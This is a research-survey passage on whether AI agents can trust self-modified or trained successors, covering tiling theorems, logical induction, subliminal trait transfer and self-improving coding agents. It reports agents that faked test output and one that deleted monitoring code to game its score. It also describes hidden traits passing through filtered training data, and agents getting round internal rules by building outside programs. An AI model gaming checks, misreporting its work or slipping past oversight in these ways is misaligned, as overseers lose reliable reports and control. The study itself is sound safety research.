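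*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes working software of this general kind, a tower of interpreters (programs that run other programs) in which each level can change the rules of the level below. A person, a language model or a search procedure proposes a change with a proof, and a gate admits the change only if the proof checker Lean accepts the proof. In one setting, the proof must show that expressions keep any value they already had. The gate allowed a change that makes a number act as a multiplication function, so that `(2 3 4)` gives 24 while `(+ 1 2)` still gives 3. It rejected a change that would have doubled every numerical result.

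A gate can change too, but only through the gate one level up. This doesn't contradict Löb's theorem, because the proofs concern what a change does to the interpreter, not whether Lean is sound. Lean's small proof-checking core stays outside the tower, and users have to trust it.

This is a good way to control changes that go through the gate. But an agent forbidden to alter its checker could build a separate program without one and have it do the work, which is the weakness Omohundro saw in locking the goal code. This wouldn't break the agent's internal rule, and the agent needn't be trying to cheat. It might find that an outside program reaches its goal faster.

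The designers could apply the external rule to building such programs. If that rule demands a proof that the new program will act safely, the Löbian obstacle returns, and the agent can't even build an exact copy of itself on another machine. If they relax the external rule to permit this, the agent can use the relaxed rule to get around the internal one. They could also forbid the agent from building any agents, but then they would need a definition of "agent" that covers every script, machine and hired helper that might carry out a plan.

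Fallenstein and Soares point out that a self-improving system might come to run on many computers, with no single part acting as the agent. They therefore model self-modification like any other action, so leaving the program unchanged counts as choosing an identical successor.

Treating inaction as a choice causes trouble for the Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is better than carrying on. Fallenstein and Soares observe that the machine can't prove its own proof system consistent. It therefore can't rule out that the system is inconsistent, in which case it could find a proof for any act and might, by luck, find one for the best possible act. So the machine can't prove that any rewrite would be strictly better than staying as it is.

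## Trust by expected utility instead of proof

An agent that acts only on proof can't make a copy on real hardware, because every real copying process has some chance of going wrong, so the agent can't prove that the copy will be safe. In the earlier example, about one copy in 900 of a 70-billion-parameter model had at least one wrong bit. An agent that maximises expected utility can take this risk into account instead. Suppose, pessimistically, that any wrong bit makes the copy set the registers wrongly. With the payoffs of the register example, making the copy has an expected utility of 1,020 × 899/900 − 1,000, or about 18.9, compared with 0 for not making it.

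The hardware may be faulty, the parent may be wrong about its surroundings (for example, another program may be writing to the registers), and its reasoning may contain mistakes. The parent can include all of these doubts in one expected utility.

A parent that accepts small risks no longer has to prove that any act its successor proves safe really is safe. It needs only the weaker belief that an act is very probably safe if the successor is very confident that it is. But an exact copy reasons just as the parent does, so the parent must then trust its own probabilities, and self-reference can cause problems for that kind of trust too.

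### A sentence about its own probability

Suppose somebody shows an agent the sentence "You give this sentence a probability below 30%." If the agent knows its own probabilities exactly, no probability it gives the sentence is consistent. If it gives less than 30%, it knows the sentence is true and should have given it 100%. If it gives 30% or more, it knows the sentence is false and should have given it 0%.

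In 2013 Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász found a way out, which is to let the agent know its own probabilities to within any margin of error, however small, but not exactly. In symbols, for any numbers *a* and *b*,

if *a* < P(φ) < *b*, then P("*a* < P(φ) < *b*") = 1.

Under this rule the agent assigns the sentence a probability of exactly 30%. It is certain that its probability lies between 29.99% and 30.01%, and within any narrower range around 30%. But it can't tell whether its probability is very slightly below 30%, and thinks there is a 30% chance that it is. An outsider can see that the sentence is false, since 30% is not below 30%, but the agent doesn't know its own probability precisely enough to notice. It couldn't assign 20% or 50%, because it would then be certain whether its probability was below 30%.

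The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes the result as a "loophole" in a 1936 theorem by the logician Alfred Tarski. Tarski showed that a consistent formal language of the usual kind can't define truth for its own sentences. The new result shows that such a language can contain a nearly accurate description of the probabilities an agent assigns to those sentences.

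The proof shows that suitable probabilities exist but gives no way to compute them. The original construction also adds a special symbol to the language to stand for the probabilities. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* looks for probabilities that an ordinary formula defines and that are accurate about that very formula. "Limit-computable" means that a program could produce guesses that approach the right values, but with no way to tell how close they are, so the guesses would not be very useful to a parent that has to decide by a deadline.

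A parent with such beliefs can still have trouble using them to make decisions. To decide whether to build a copy, it has to consider what would happen if it did and if it didn't. If it is already certain that it won't build one, it gives building one probability zero, and the rule hardly constrains its beliefs about what would happen if it did.

### Why Löb's theorem does not carry over

Also in 2013, as Demski and colleagues recount, Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Under a probabilistic version, an agent that could prove "if I give φ a probability of at least 90%, then φ is true" would be able to prove φ.

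The statement 0 = 1 is a counterexample when used as φ. The agent can prove that 0 = 1 is false, so it is certain of that. It also knows that the probabilities of a statement and its opposite add up to 1, so it can prove that it gives 0 = 1 a probability below 90%. In logic, an "if" statement with a false condition is true, so the agent can prove "if I give 0 = 1 a probability of at least 90%, then 0 = 1" without being able to prove 0 = 1.

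This argument doesn't work for PA, because a proof that 0 = 1 is false doesn't rule out a proof that 0 = 1 is true. If PA were inconsistent, both proofs would exist. By contrast, if a statement has a probability of 100%, its negation must have a probability of 0%.

When probability replaces proof, the original proof of Löb's theorem fails at the step from "L is provable" to "it is provable that L is provable". An agent that gives L a probability of at least 90% can be certain only that it gives L at least, say, 89.999%. The gap can be as small as you like but never zero. This stops the proof because L refers to one exact threshold, and the later steps reach their conclusion only for a slightly higher one.

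Armstrong's observation removes a barrier, but as Demski and colleagues point out, he didn't show that any agent will trust its successor.

### What a logical inductor believes about its later self

Standard probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about mathematics. It requires an agent to be at least as sure of every mathematical truth as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. The output of a known program on a known input is a mathematical truth, so a parent that met this standard and knew its successor's program and input could not be uncertain about what the successor would calculate.

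*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that does allow such uncertainty. It treats the agent's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise, so if the agent gives φ a probability of 50%, anyone can buy or sell a share for 50 cents. A slow theorem prover settles one statement after another. The agent is a *logical inductor* if no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. A trader could exploit any efficiently computable pattern that the prices ignored, so the prices come to reflect all such patterns. For example, if nobody can efficiently predict the distant digits of π, the agent learns to give each a 10% chance of being a 7.

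A logical inductor can also learn to rely on somebody else's results. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) compares it to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checks enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims to start believing the rest. A logical inductor could judge an assistant by its track record, whereas the proof-based machine in Weaver's example had to check every line of its assistant's proofs.

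An inductor also doesn't have to restrict its trust to weaker proof systems. If it starts from PA, it learns to expect no contradiction from PA, or even from ZFC, in proofs up to any length that a program can specify (assuming that both systems are consistent). It never becomes certain that no contradiction exists at all. If somebody efficiently generates a list of programs that all halt, the inductor also learns to expect each one to halt, often long before it could finish running it, though it can't solve the halting problem in general.

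The error in its beliefs about its own current probabilities shrinks over time. If it considers a new version of the 30% sentence each day, the probabilities it assigns approach 30%.

Its beliefs about its later probabilities matter more for a parent. Today's probability for φ is approximately the average of the probabilities it expects to have later. Garrabrant and colleagues show that this isn't enough for trust. Suppose an agent gives φ 50% and is sure that its later self will find out whether φ is true, then give φ 0% if it is true and 100% if it is false. The average is still 50%, yet the agent expects its later self to be wrong in both cases.

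A stronger theorem rules this out. In the long run, if a logical inductor conditions on later giving φ a probability above 95%, it gives φ a probability of at least about 95%, even if its current unconditional probability for φ is low. This is the closest the theory comes to the principle "if I prove it, it is true", which a proof-based parent can't establish.

Garrabrant and colleagues state the theorem for approximate information about the inductor's later probabilities, because exact information can give it a reason to disagree with them. An example is the sentence "My later self will give this sentence a probability below 50%." If the inductor learns that the later probability will be exactly 50%, it should conclude that the sentence is false rather than adopt that probability. If it learns only that the later probability will be extremely close to 50%, it gives the sentence a probability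 of about 50%.

These guarantees hold only in the long run, and nobody has a good bound on how long that is. This is their main weakness for a parent about to send off a copy, because the inductor may make any finite number of mistakes first, and a decision the parent makes only once could be one of them. Garrabrant and colleagues also call the algorithm impractical and note that it doesn't make decisions. An agent can be right to trust its successor's beliefs and still disagree with how the successor acts on them.

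### When an agent wants to change its later self

Demski and colleagues define trusting an agent as not preferring to modify it, so trust covers the agent's decisions as well as its beliefs. The agent and the one trusting it can be a parent and its successor, the same agent at two times, or a person and an AI, with either trusting the other. An AI that trusted people in this sense would not try to influence their decision to switch it off.

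An ordinary agent can fail to trust even an exact copy of itself with the same goal. The standard example is *counterfactual mugging*, which Vladimir Nesov described in 2009. Omega, a being that predicts the agent perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. The agent knows these rules before the toss.

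Before the toss, being an agent that pays is worth

½ × (−$10) + ½ × $100 = $45,

and being an agent that refuses is worth nothing. Once the coin has landed heads, the $100 is out of reach and paying just loses $10. An agent that updates on what it sees will refuse. Its earlier self would therefore like to turn it into an agent that pays, and should be willing to spend up to $45 to do so.

The copying worked correctly, and both selves want money and calculate correctly. They conflict because one of them has seen the coin. Comparing their files or utility functions would not reveal this conflict.

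Omega doesn't have to be a perfect predictor for this to happen. If it predicts correctly with probability *q*, paying is worth 50*q* − 5 dollars and refusing is worth 50(1 − *q*), so paying is better whenever *q* is above 55%. Another program that could read the agent's code might well be that accurate. Demski and colleagues also mention threats of retaliation that would leave the agent itself worse off, which an agent following ordinary decision theory would not carry out when the time came.

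### Updateless decision theory

Wei Dai proposed *updateless decision theory*, or UDT, in 2009. In both versions of UDT, an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would be in.

*UDT 1.0* chooses its response to one observation at a time. For an observation *o*, it picks the action *a* with the highest

E(*u* | π(*o*) = *a*),

where *u* is utility and π(*o*) = *a* means "I respond to *o* with *a*". The agent calculates this expected value with the probabilities it had before it observed *o*. When the coin lands heads, it still compares $45 with $0, and it pays.

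*UDT 1.1* chooses a whole policy at once, with a response to every possible observation. Dai introduced it in 2010 because UDT 1.0 can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets its choice, hears that this is its second turn, and presses again. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that its other choice is red, the expected payoff is $4 for red and $2 for green, so UDT 1.0 picks red. If it reasons the same way on the other turn, it picks red again and gets $5. UDT 1.1 compares complete policies and picks green both times.

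Both versions can use evidence. Suppose Omega's coin is biased and Omega first shows the agent some practice tosses. If Omega bases its prediction on what the agent would do after seeing those same tosses, UDT 1.1 uses them to estimate the bias and pays only if the probability of heads is below 10/11.

### Three tiling theorems

Demski and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, UDT agents have no reason to modify themselves. In their model, for every self-modifying action there is another action that looks the same from outside but leaves the agent unchanged. For example, instead of rewiring its own circuits, a robot could convincingly pretend to do so.

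Their first theorem shows that UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself. It assumes only *Policy Fairness*, which means that an agent's reward depends on what it does and not on how it decides. For any policy that involves self-modification, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without it, and by Policy Fairness the two are equally good. The proof is short because a single calculation fixes every response in advance. The Vingean principle requires an agent to trust another whose actions it can't predict, but no agent in the proof has to do this. A powerful agent also couldn't feasibly work out every response at the start.

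The second theorem reaches the same conclusion for UDT 1.0, with an added assumption called *Policy Coordination*. If some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, then each action in that policy, considered alone, must also look at least as good as the agent's own action. This excludes traps such as the red button. Demski and colleagues find the result unsatisfying because the agent trusts itself only by assuming that its decisions are good.

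The third theorem replaces that assumption with more specific ones. Suppose an agent can write 2 in the first register in the morning or leave it at 0, and can write 6 in the second register in the evening or leave it at 0. In the evening it can't see what it did in the morning. The payoffs are as before, so the agent loses 1,000 if it writes only the 2 or only the 6. In the morning it can also write 2 and rewire itself so that it must write 6 in the evening.

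The theorem makes five assumptions:

- *Limited Self-Modification:* a self-modifying action changes the response to exactly one other observation, and the response it forces is not itself a self-modification.
- *Fine-Grained Fairness:* rewiring is worth exactly as much as its twin would be if the agent were going to give the forced response anyway.
- *Faith in Joint Argmax:* the agent expects to do at least as well by leaving its evening self to work out the evening half of the best pair of actions as it would with the best pair itself. ("Argmax" means the option with the highest value.)
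- *Action Coordination:* the agent is certain that the evening action that looks best when considered alone also belongs to the best pair.
- *Knowledge of Decision Procedure:* the agent is certain that it will choose by UDT 1.0, though it need not know which action that will be.

Let *m* be the self-modifying action, *m̂* its twin, and *k* the evening action it forces. Write E(*x*, *y*) for the expected utility of doing *x* in the morning and *y* in the evening, and E(*x*) for that of doing *x* in the morning without specifying the evening. The proof compares *m* with the ordinary morning actions, which change nothing in the agent:

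1. E(*m*) = E(*m̂*, *k*), by Fine-Grained Fairness. In the example, both are worth 20.
2. This is at most the highest E(*a*, *k*) for any ordinary morning action *a*, because *m̂* is one of those actions.
3. That is at most the highest E(*a*, *b*) for any ordinary morning action *a* and any evening action *b*, because *k* is one of the evening actions.
4. That is at most the highest E(*a*, "the evening half of the best pair"), by Faith in Joint Argmax. The evening action now appears only as a description.
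5. That equals the highest E(*a*, "the evening action that looks best alone"), by Action Coordination.
6. That equals the highest E(*a*), by Knowledge of Decision Procedure. The agent is already certain that it will do what looks best in the evening, so adding this as a condition changes nothing.

So the self-modifying action is worth no more than the best ordinary action. In the example, the agent can write 2 and let its later self decide what to do in the evening.

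Without Action Coordination, the agent in this example could want to rewire itself. Suppose it starts out thinking there is less than about a 49.5% chance that it will write 2 in the morning. In the evening it will then think it safer to leave the second register alone. Writing 2 in the morning would therefore lose 1,000, while leaving the register alone would earn 0 and rewiring would earn 20.

This theorem, unlike the one for UDT 1.1, satisfies the Vingean principle, at least formally. The agent trusts its later self because it knows how that self will decide, and it doesn't need to know what the decision will be.

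### Knowing how good an unknown choice will be

Demski and colleagues criticise their own assumption of Faith in Joint Argmax. Under this assumption, the agent doesn't need to know which action its later self will choose, but it must either know exactly how good that action will be or overestimate it. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and think it almost violates the Vingean principle.

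In the register example, suppose the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that its evening calculation will go wrong. Writing 2 and leaving the evening to its later self is then worth 0.99 × 20 − 0.01 × 1,000, or 9.8, while rewiring is still worth 20, so the agent prefers to rewire. This would be harmless here because the agent already knows that 6 is the right number, but an agent with mistaken estimates could prefer a harmful change for the same reason. The theorem therefore excludes the small doubts about a successor's reasoning that made expected utility attractive.

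The proof also uses expected values inside other expected values, so the agent needs probabilities about its own probabilities. The 2013 work on probabilistic reflection could supply them without contradiction, but they can't be computed. Logical induction is computable but fits badly with UDT, because a UDT agent acts on the commitments it would have made early on, when a logical inductor's probabilities can be almost anything.

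Limited Self-Modification is another severe restriction, since almost any real change to a program affects many responses. Demski and colleagues expect others can relax it a good deal, but not remove it for agents that learn, because an agent can't observe all the consequences of a permanent change in finite time.

### A weaker assumption for agents that learn

A 2026 follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, allows the agent's estimate of its later choice to be off by some amount ε. This error enters the proof at step 4 and the later steps don't enlarge it, so rewiring can look better than the best ordinary action by at most ε. In the example with the 1% doubt, ε is 10.2, the difference between 20 and 9.8.

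The follow-up then also allows for errors in steps 5 and 6, which add to the total. It considers an agent that repeatedly faces the same kind of decision and learns from the rewards. Under further conditions, the agent's average error per round tends to zero, and so does the average advantage it sees in modifying itself.

That is progress on the chess-move problem, because the agent can now learn how good its later choices are. But an average can tend to zero even if the mistakes never stop. If the agent makes a mistake in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, it makes 1,000 mistakes in the first million rounds, a rate of 0.1% that keeps falling. Such an agent would do well at most repeated tasks, but any one of its mistakes could be a harmful self-modification that is permanent.

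One version of the result also requires that the agent's morning and evening choices be statistically independent, and that one morning action be best whatever happens in the evening. Another version drops independence but still requires the agent's actual morning action to be best for every possible evening action. The register example meets neither version's requirements, because writing 2 is best if the agent will write 6 in the evening and disastrous if it won't.

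The last version avoids these requirements by committing the agent to try every combination of ordinary actions infinitely often, though more and more rarely. The agent doesn't have to try the self-modifications themselves, which is a big advantage when it can't undo them. But each wrong combination in the register example loses the agent 1,000. The average reward for each combination also has to stay constant while the agent learns. An agent that gets only one chance can't explore at all, as the follow-up acknowledges, and a parent that sends a single copy to a distant machine may have only one chance.

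The proof also assumes that the agent has the same probabilities before and after the modification. A separate copy would start with the parent's probabilities, but these would diverge as the copy learned from its own observations. The follow-up leaves this problem open, so the result fits an agent that rewrites itself better than one that builds a separate successor.

All of these theorems also assume that the hardware works correctly, and the model that Demski and colleagues use assumes that a self-modification always works as intended. A real parent would have to add the risk of a bad copy separately, as in the calculation with one faulty copy in 900.

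## Successors made by training or by editing

The tiling theorems assume that an agent is certain how its successor will make decisions. Developers of current AI systems make successors by training a network or editing the software around one, and neither method provides that certainty.

A parent that makes a copy can verify it by comparing the copy's hash with that of its own file. A parent that trains a better successor has no file to compare it with. To have one, it would need to know in advance which weights the training should produce, which would make the training unnecessary. Editing is easier to check because the parent can compare the old and new programs and see every line that differs, though it still has to find out what those differences do.

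The parent has no original to compare the successor with, but it can read the training data and remove whatever it doesn't want the successor to learn. Experiments on *subliminal learning* show that the successor can still pick up an unwanted trait from the remaining data.

### A preference passed on in numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment on open models, mainly Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7 billion parameters. It goes like this:

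1. Give the model standing instructions to love some animal, for example wolves, and to think about it all the time. This model is the teacher.
2. Ask the teacher to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. Throw away every answer that contains anything but numbers and separators, and keep 10,000 of the rest.
4. Train a fresh copy of the original model on those answers. This is the student, and it never sees the instruction about wolves.
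5. Ask the student 50 questions of the type "What is your favorite animal?", 100 times each, and count the answers that mention a wolf.

Qwen originally mentioned a wolf in 8.9% of its answers. The best student, trained only on numbers, did so in 50.4%. The rate reached 97.9% when Nief and colleagues told the model that it was ChatGPT during both training and questioning.

The student with the 50.4% rate mentioned a wolf in only 12.9% of its answers once the researchers removed the standing instructions it had trained with. A parent that tested its successor without those instructions could easily miss the change.

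So did the method of training. *LoRA*, a cheap and common method, leaves each block of original weights W₀ alone and learns a small correction to it, so that the block becomes

W₀ + (α/*r*)BA.

Here α is a fixed scale, B and A are thin tables of numbers, and *r*, the *rank*, is the length of their shorter side. For a block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a correction of rank 8 has about 65,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million. The preference for wolves passed on best at middling ranks, with the student mentioning wolves in 1.0% of its answers at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. The effect disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights, so they call it a fragile artefact of LoRA.

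That conclusion looks too strong, because the preference can pass to the student without LoRA. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained all the weights of a much smaller model, Pythia-160M, by plain gradient descent, and the student still acquired the preference. In some models, though, the strength of the effect evidently depends on LoRA.

According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), the transfer seems to depend on a few places in the data where teachers with different preferences would have written different numbers. Leaving those places out of training mostly removes the transfer. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examines the same process inside the model. An instruction like "You love cats" acts much like a fixed list of numbers added to the teacher's internal activity,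 and the student learns to add a similar list as it learns to reproduce the teacher's output.

### Why the starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues offered a theorem as an explanation. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) restates it: if the teacher and the student start from the same weights, a small enough step of imitation, on *any* data, can't move the student away from the teacher, as measured by the loss that the teacher's training reduced.

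A model with only two weights, *p* and *q*, shows why. Both start at 1. The model outputs *p* + *q* on the number task, and *q* when somebody asks how much it likes owls. Somebody then makes a teacher by raising *q* to 1.1, which raises its output on the number task from 2 to 2.1. The student still has the original weights, so it outputs 2, and training pushes it towards 2.1. The number task doesn't show which weight changed, so training raises both equally, to 1.05, and the student now matches the teacher's number exactly. Its answer to the owl question has also risen from 1 to 1.05, although nobody trained it on that question.

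The general argument takes a few lines. Let Δ be the small change in weights that produced the teacher, and let J be the table that gives the effect of each weight on the outputs for the training data. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. A training step of size η that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by

ηJᵀJΔ,

where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged. To find out whether this points the same way as the teacher's change, multiply the two entry by entry and add up the products. The total is η‖JΔ‖², a sum of squares, so it is never negative.

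The theorem covers one small step and doesn't determine how far the student moves. If the teacher's change has no effect on the number task, JΔ is zero and the student learns nothing from it. The argument also requires the teacher and student to share a starting point. Suppose a different student outputs 3*p* − *q* on the number task, which is again 2 when both weights are 1. To reach 2.1, training changes *p* to 1.03 and *q* to 0.99, and the student's preference for owls falls slightly.

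In early experiments, transfer between models with different starting weights mostly failed. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) therefore treats shared starting weights as a requirement, on the grounds that a student can link a pattern of numbers to a preference only if its internals resemble the teacher's. Tang and colleagues tested this by varying one shared property at a time. They trained many students in each condition and counted those that preferred the animal more strongly than every control student did. The control students were trained on numbers from an unbiased model.

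| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

Even the smallest of these effects was well beyond chance. The effect can therefore occur without a shared starting model, but it is then usually slight when the data are numbers.

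It can be larger when the student trains on more than the teacher's finished text. In a common method, the student generates the text itself and trains on the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next word. Tang and colleagues found that this method passed a preference for bears between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, with no consistent advantage when the teacher and student were the same model. The student's text contained no references to bears, but the student still trained on the teacher's probabilities for animal words. When the researchers removed those words from the calculation, the transfer dropped sharply, though not to zero between identical models.

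### What a check of the data misses

An AI that trains its successor from its own starting weights, on text it has written, creates the conditions in which the effect is strongest. It can read every line of that text and find nothing wrong, because the problem is not in any single line. Part of the signal may lie only in how often each number appears. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that kept only the original frequencies, 40% to 92% of the transfer survived in the Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in the OLMo models. Earlier research on larger models found that shuffling the numbers largely destroyed the signal, so a precaution that works for one model may fail for another.

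The parent also can't judge the risk from its own behaviour. In the experiments with probabilities, Tang and colleagues used invented documents to give teachers their preference. The teachers were about equally biased whether the statements about bears came at the start or the end of each document, but they passed on much less of the bias when the statements came at the start.

*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often become more likely to express traits *related* to the teacher's. A parent that asked its successor only about wolves might miss a new fondness for a similar animal. A teacher can also influence a student without writing any of its training data. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge model scored a student's answers, and its hidden preference sometimes reached the student through the scores. When a judge with the same preference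 had a different underlying model, it favoured different answers, and the researchers detected no transfer.

The nearest substitute for comparing a successor with an original is comparing it with a control. As Tang and colleagues did, the parent can train a second successor in the same way on data from a model that lacks the suspected trait. This requires a model without the trait and some idea of which trait to test for. The parent might also examine the successor's weights. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes a way to identify acquired traits from the LoRA correction, using directions for words that the researchers compute from the original model. The method does not need the training data.

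A parent cannot compare a trained successor with a standard, and it cannot establish by reading the training data that the process was harmless. It therefore has more reason to rely on experiments that test the successor and controls than on the process.

### Agents that edit their own code

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would switch to a rewrite of its own code only after proving that switching now is better than keeping the old code. Keeping the old code leaves open the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so the proof already takes all later improvements into account. Zhang and colleagues point out that one such theorem covers every further level of self-improvement.

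Almost no useful change to a real program comes with a proof like that. For example, a new search tool's usefulness to a coding agent depends on which bugs the agent encounters, and nobody has axioms that describe those bugs. Zhang and colleagues observe that builders of working systems have given up on such proofs and use statistics from tests instead.

The best-known example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues built in 2025. It keeps an archive of coding agents, starting with a single simple one, and repeats a cycle:

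1. Pick a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few children.
2. Show the parent's records of failed tasks to a language model, which suggests an improvement to the parent's code.
3. Have the parent make the change, producing a child.
4. Test the child on programming tasks, and add it to the archive if it can still edit code.

The language model inside the agents stayed the same, and only the program around it changed, for instance through better tools for editing files. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

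A child can stay in the archive with a lower score than its parent, which a Gödel machine would never accept. Keeping such children is sensible in a search because a poor agent may have good descendants, but it also means that staying in the archive is no evidence that a change was an improvement.

Unlike a proof of real benefit, the scores can also rise without any real improvement. Some of the agents claimed to have run tests they had not run, and made up the output. The researchers set the system to reduce this fault, which they measured using markers that the software printed whenever an agent actually used a tool. One descendant achieved a perfect score by deleting the code that printed the markers. The detector no longer found false claims, but the fault remained. This descendant is like the successor in the register example that raises the counter and ignores the registers.

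Anyone who compared the edited descendant with its parent could see which lines had been deleted, whereas comparing weights before and after training would show millions of small, unlabeled changes.

Wang, Piękos and colleagues, in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found a different problem with choosing parents by their scores, which is that an agent's own score poorly predicted how good its descendants would be. Suppose one agent solves 50% of the tasks and its three children solve 41%, 38% and 44%, while another solves 44% and its children 52%, 57% and 50%. A search guided by the agents' own scores would continue from the first. Wang and colleagues instead estimate the value of an agent's *clade*, a biologist's term for an ancestor and all its descendants, by combining the descendants' scores. In the example, the children's scores average 41% and 53%, so the search continues from the second agent.

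"Huxley-Gödel Machine" proves that a search with access to the true value of every clade (an agent and all its descendants) would achieve what the Gödel machine does. Most of those descendants don't exist yet, so the system estimates each clade's value from the ones that do. It beat earlier methods on SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot in less time. Its best agent from SWE-bench Verified also outperformed SWE-agent, a leading agent designed by people, on a different set of tasks when both used the same language model, which is good evidence that the improvement was more than skill at one test.

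Looking further ahead doesn't help a parent that cares about its goal if the measure is wrong. For example, a clade that has learned to delete markers gets excellent scores in every generation.

Removing the outside tests would probably be worse. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which language models without outside feedback failed to correct their own reasoning and often did worse after revising it. The Darwin Gödel Machine still depends on human-built benchmarks. A later design, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, lets the evaluators change along with the agents but keeps the evaluators fixed within each period so that scores from the same period are comparable.

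### How many candidates a test can judge

Even an honest test is less informative when an agent uses it to choose among many possible successors. Suppose the agent tries M candidates on the same *n* tasks, drawn at random from the work they will have to do. With 95% confidence, every candidate's measured success rate is within

√(ln(40M)/(2*n*))

of its true one. With 200 tasks and a single candidate, that is about 10 percentage points. With a million candidates, it is about 21. With 2²⁰⁰ candidates, enough to include one for every possible pattern of passes and failures on the 200 tasks, it is about 60, and a perfect score shows almost nothing. Among that many candidates, one can pass all 200 tasks by having the answers built in.

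Learning theorists call this kind of flexibility *capacity*. For a family of programs that answer yes or no, capacity is the size of the largest set of questions for which every possible pattern of answers is produced by some program in the family. In 2025, theorists proved that an agent that rewrites itself keeps its ability to learn from a limited number of examples, whatever they are about, if and only if the capacity of all the designs it could ever reach stays below some fixed bound. Without such a bound, the agent can make a series of changes that each look worthwhile by its own utility function and lose the ability to learn a task it could learn before.

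The same work proposes that an agent accept a change only if the new version does better on examples set aside for validation and its capacity stays under a cap. An agent that follows both rules keeps the standard guarantees.

These are worst-case results, so exceeding a cap doesn't make failure likely. Large neural networks have enough capacity to memorise enormous amounts of data, yet they usually perform well on new examples. The proof also assumes that the examples are independent and come from one unchanging source. An agent that acts on its surroundings, or moves on to a new kind of work, breaks that assumption. The theorem covers only the ability to learn, and a successor could keep that ability but use it for another goal.

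### Drift over repeated updates

Researchers have begun to measure what happens to traits and safeguards over many updates. In their October 2026 survey, Pu and colleagues describe systems whose scores on their own acceptance tests rose while outside checks showed their answers getting worse. An agent can also accumulate so many skills in memory that it has trouble finding the right one. Further training on harmless material, or even just more stored experience, can unintentionally weaken safety by making a model less careful.

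The survey also found that studies of systems that revise their own method of improvement mostly measure gains in ability. Few check, on the same sequence of versions, whether the safeguards still work and whether people can still intervene. There is little evidence that repairs last through later versions. Pu and colleagues recommend paired continuations, in which the same system continues once with its old method of improvement and once with the revised one, on equal budgets. That would help separate the effect of the new method from that of running for longer.

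Vo and colleagues followed one trait through ten generations. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 90 examples to prefer owls, had it produce 30,000 continuations of number lists, and kept only those made up of digits and punctuation. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the filtered continuations, had that copy produce the next set, and repeated the process, so only the first teacher was trained on text about owls.

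The teacher named an owl in every answer. The first student named one in 55.6% of its answers and the tenth generation in 21.1%, averaged over three separate lines. The original model never named one in 300 attempts. After the first student, the rate fell by an average of about 10% of its remaining value per generation. A parent therefore could not rely on a few generations of training to remove a flaw.

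The trait could also be present without showing in a student's answers, which is more troubling for a parent that relies on tests. When Vo and colleagues removed the standing instructions used in the students' training, no tenth-generation student named an owl in any of its 60 answers. But the students' internal activity was still shifted in the teacher's direction on all 20 questions. The researchers then took the average difference between a tenth-generation student's activity and the original model's, and added it to the original model. With no standing instructions, the altered model named an owl in 18.9% of its answers at the strongest setting.

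The experiment probably overstates how well such traits survive. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three lines because their teachers produced unusually many usable lists. Eight teachers, trained alike except for the random seed, all named owls every time, but the share of their output that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. A line whose teacher mostly answered in words transmitted almost nothing. The study covers one mild preference in one model, and every generation started again from the same weights. The results might differ if a parent kept training a single model. In a similar experiment by Roe and colleagues with ordinary text, seven traits either faded or held steady, except in rare runs where a trait grew stronger and the model's writing got worse.

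### Models that edit their own principles

A model's goals can also change through edits to the documents in which developers define how it should behave. In *What Happens When AI Aligns Itself?*, Naam (2026) let AI models edit these documents themselves. Every model he tested added rules to make itself more honest and more diligent in protecting people from harm, and gave more weight to the wellbeing of users and society than to that of the company that created it. Naam calls the result surprisingly positive, though he publishes it alongside warnings about loss of control.

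The direction of the edits is encouraging, since nothing forced it. If Omohundro is right about how agents judge changes to their goals, the edits are some evidence of what the models already favour. But a model that had mainly learned to produce text people approve of would make the same edits. A better test would be to train one successor on the edited document and another on the original, then compare what they do when honesty puts them at a disadvantage.

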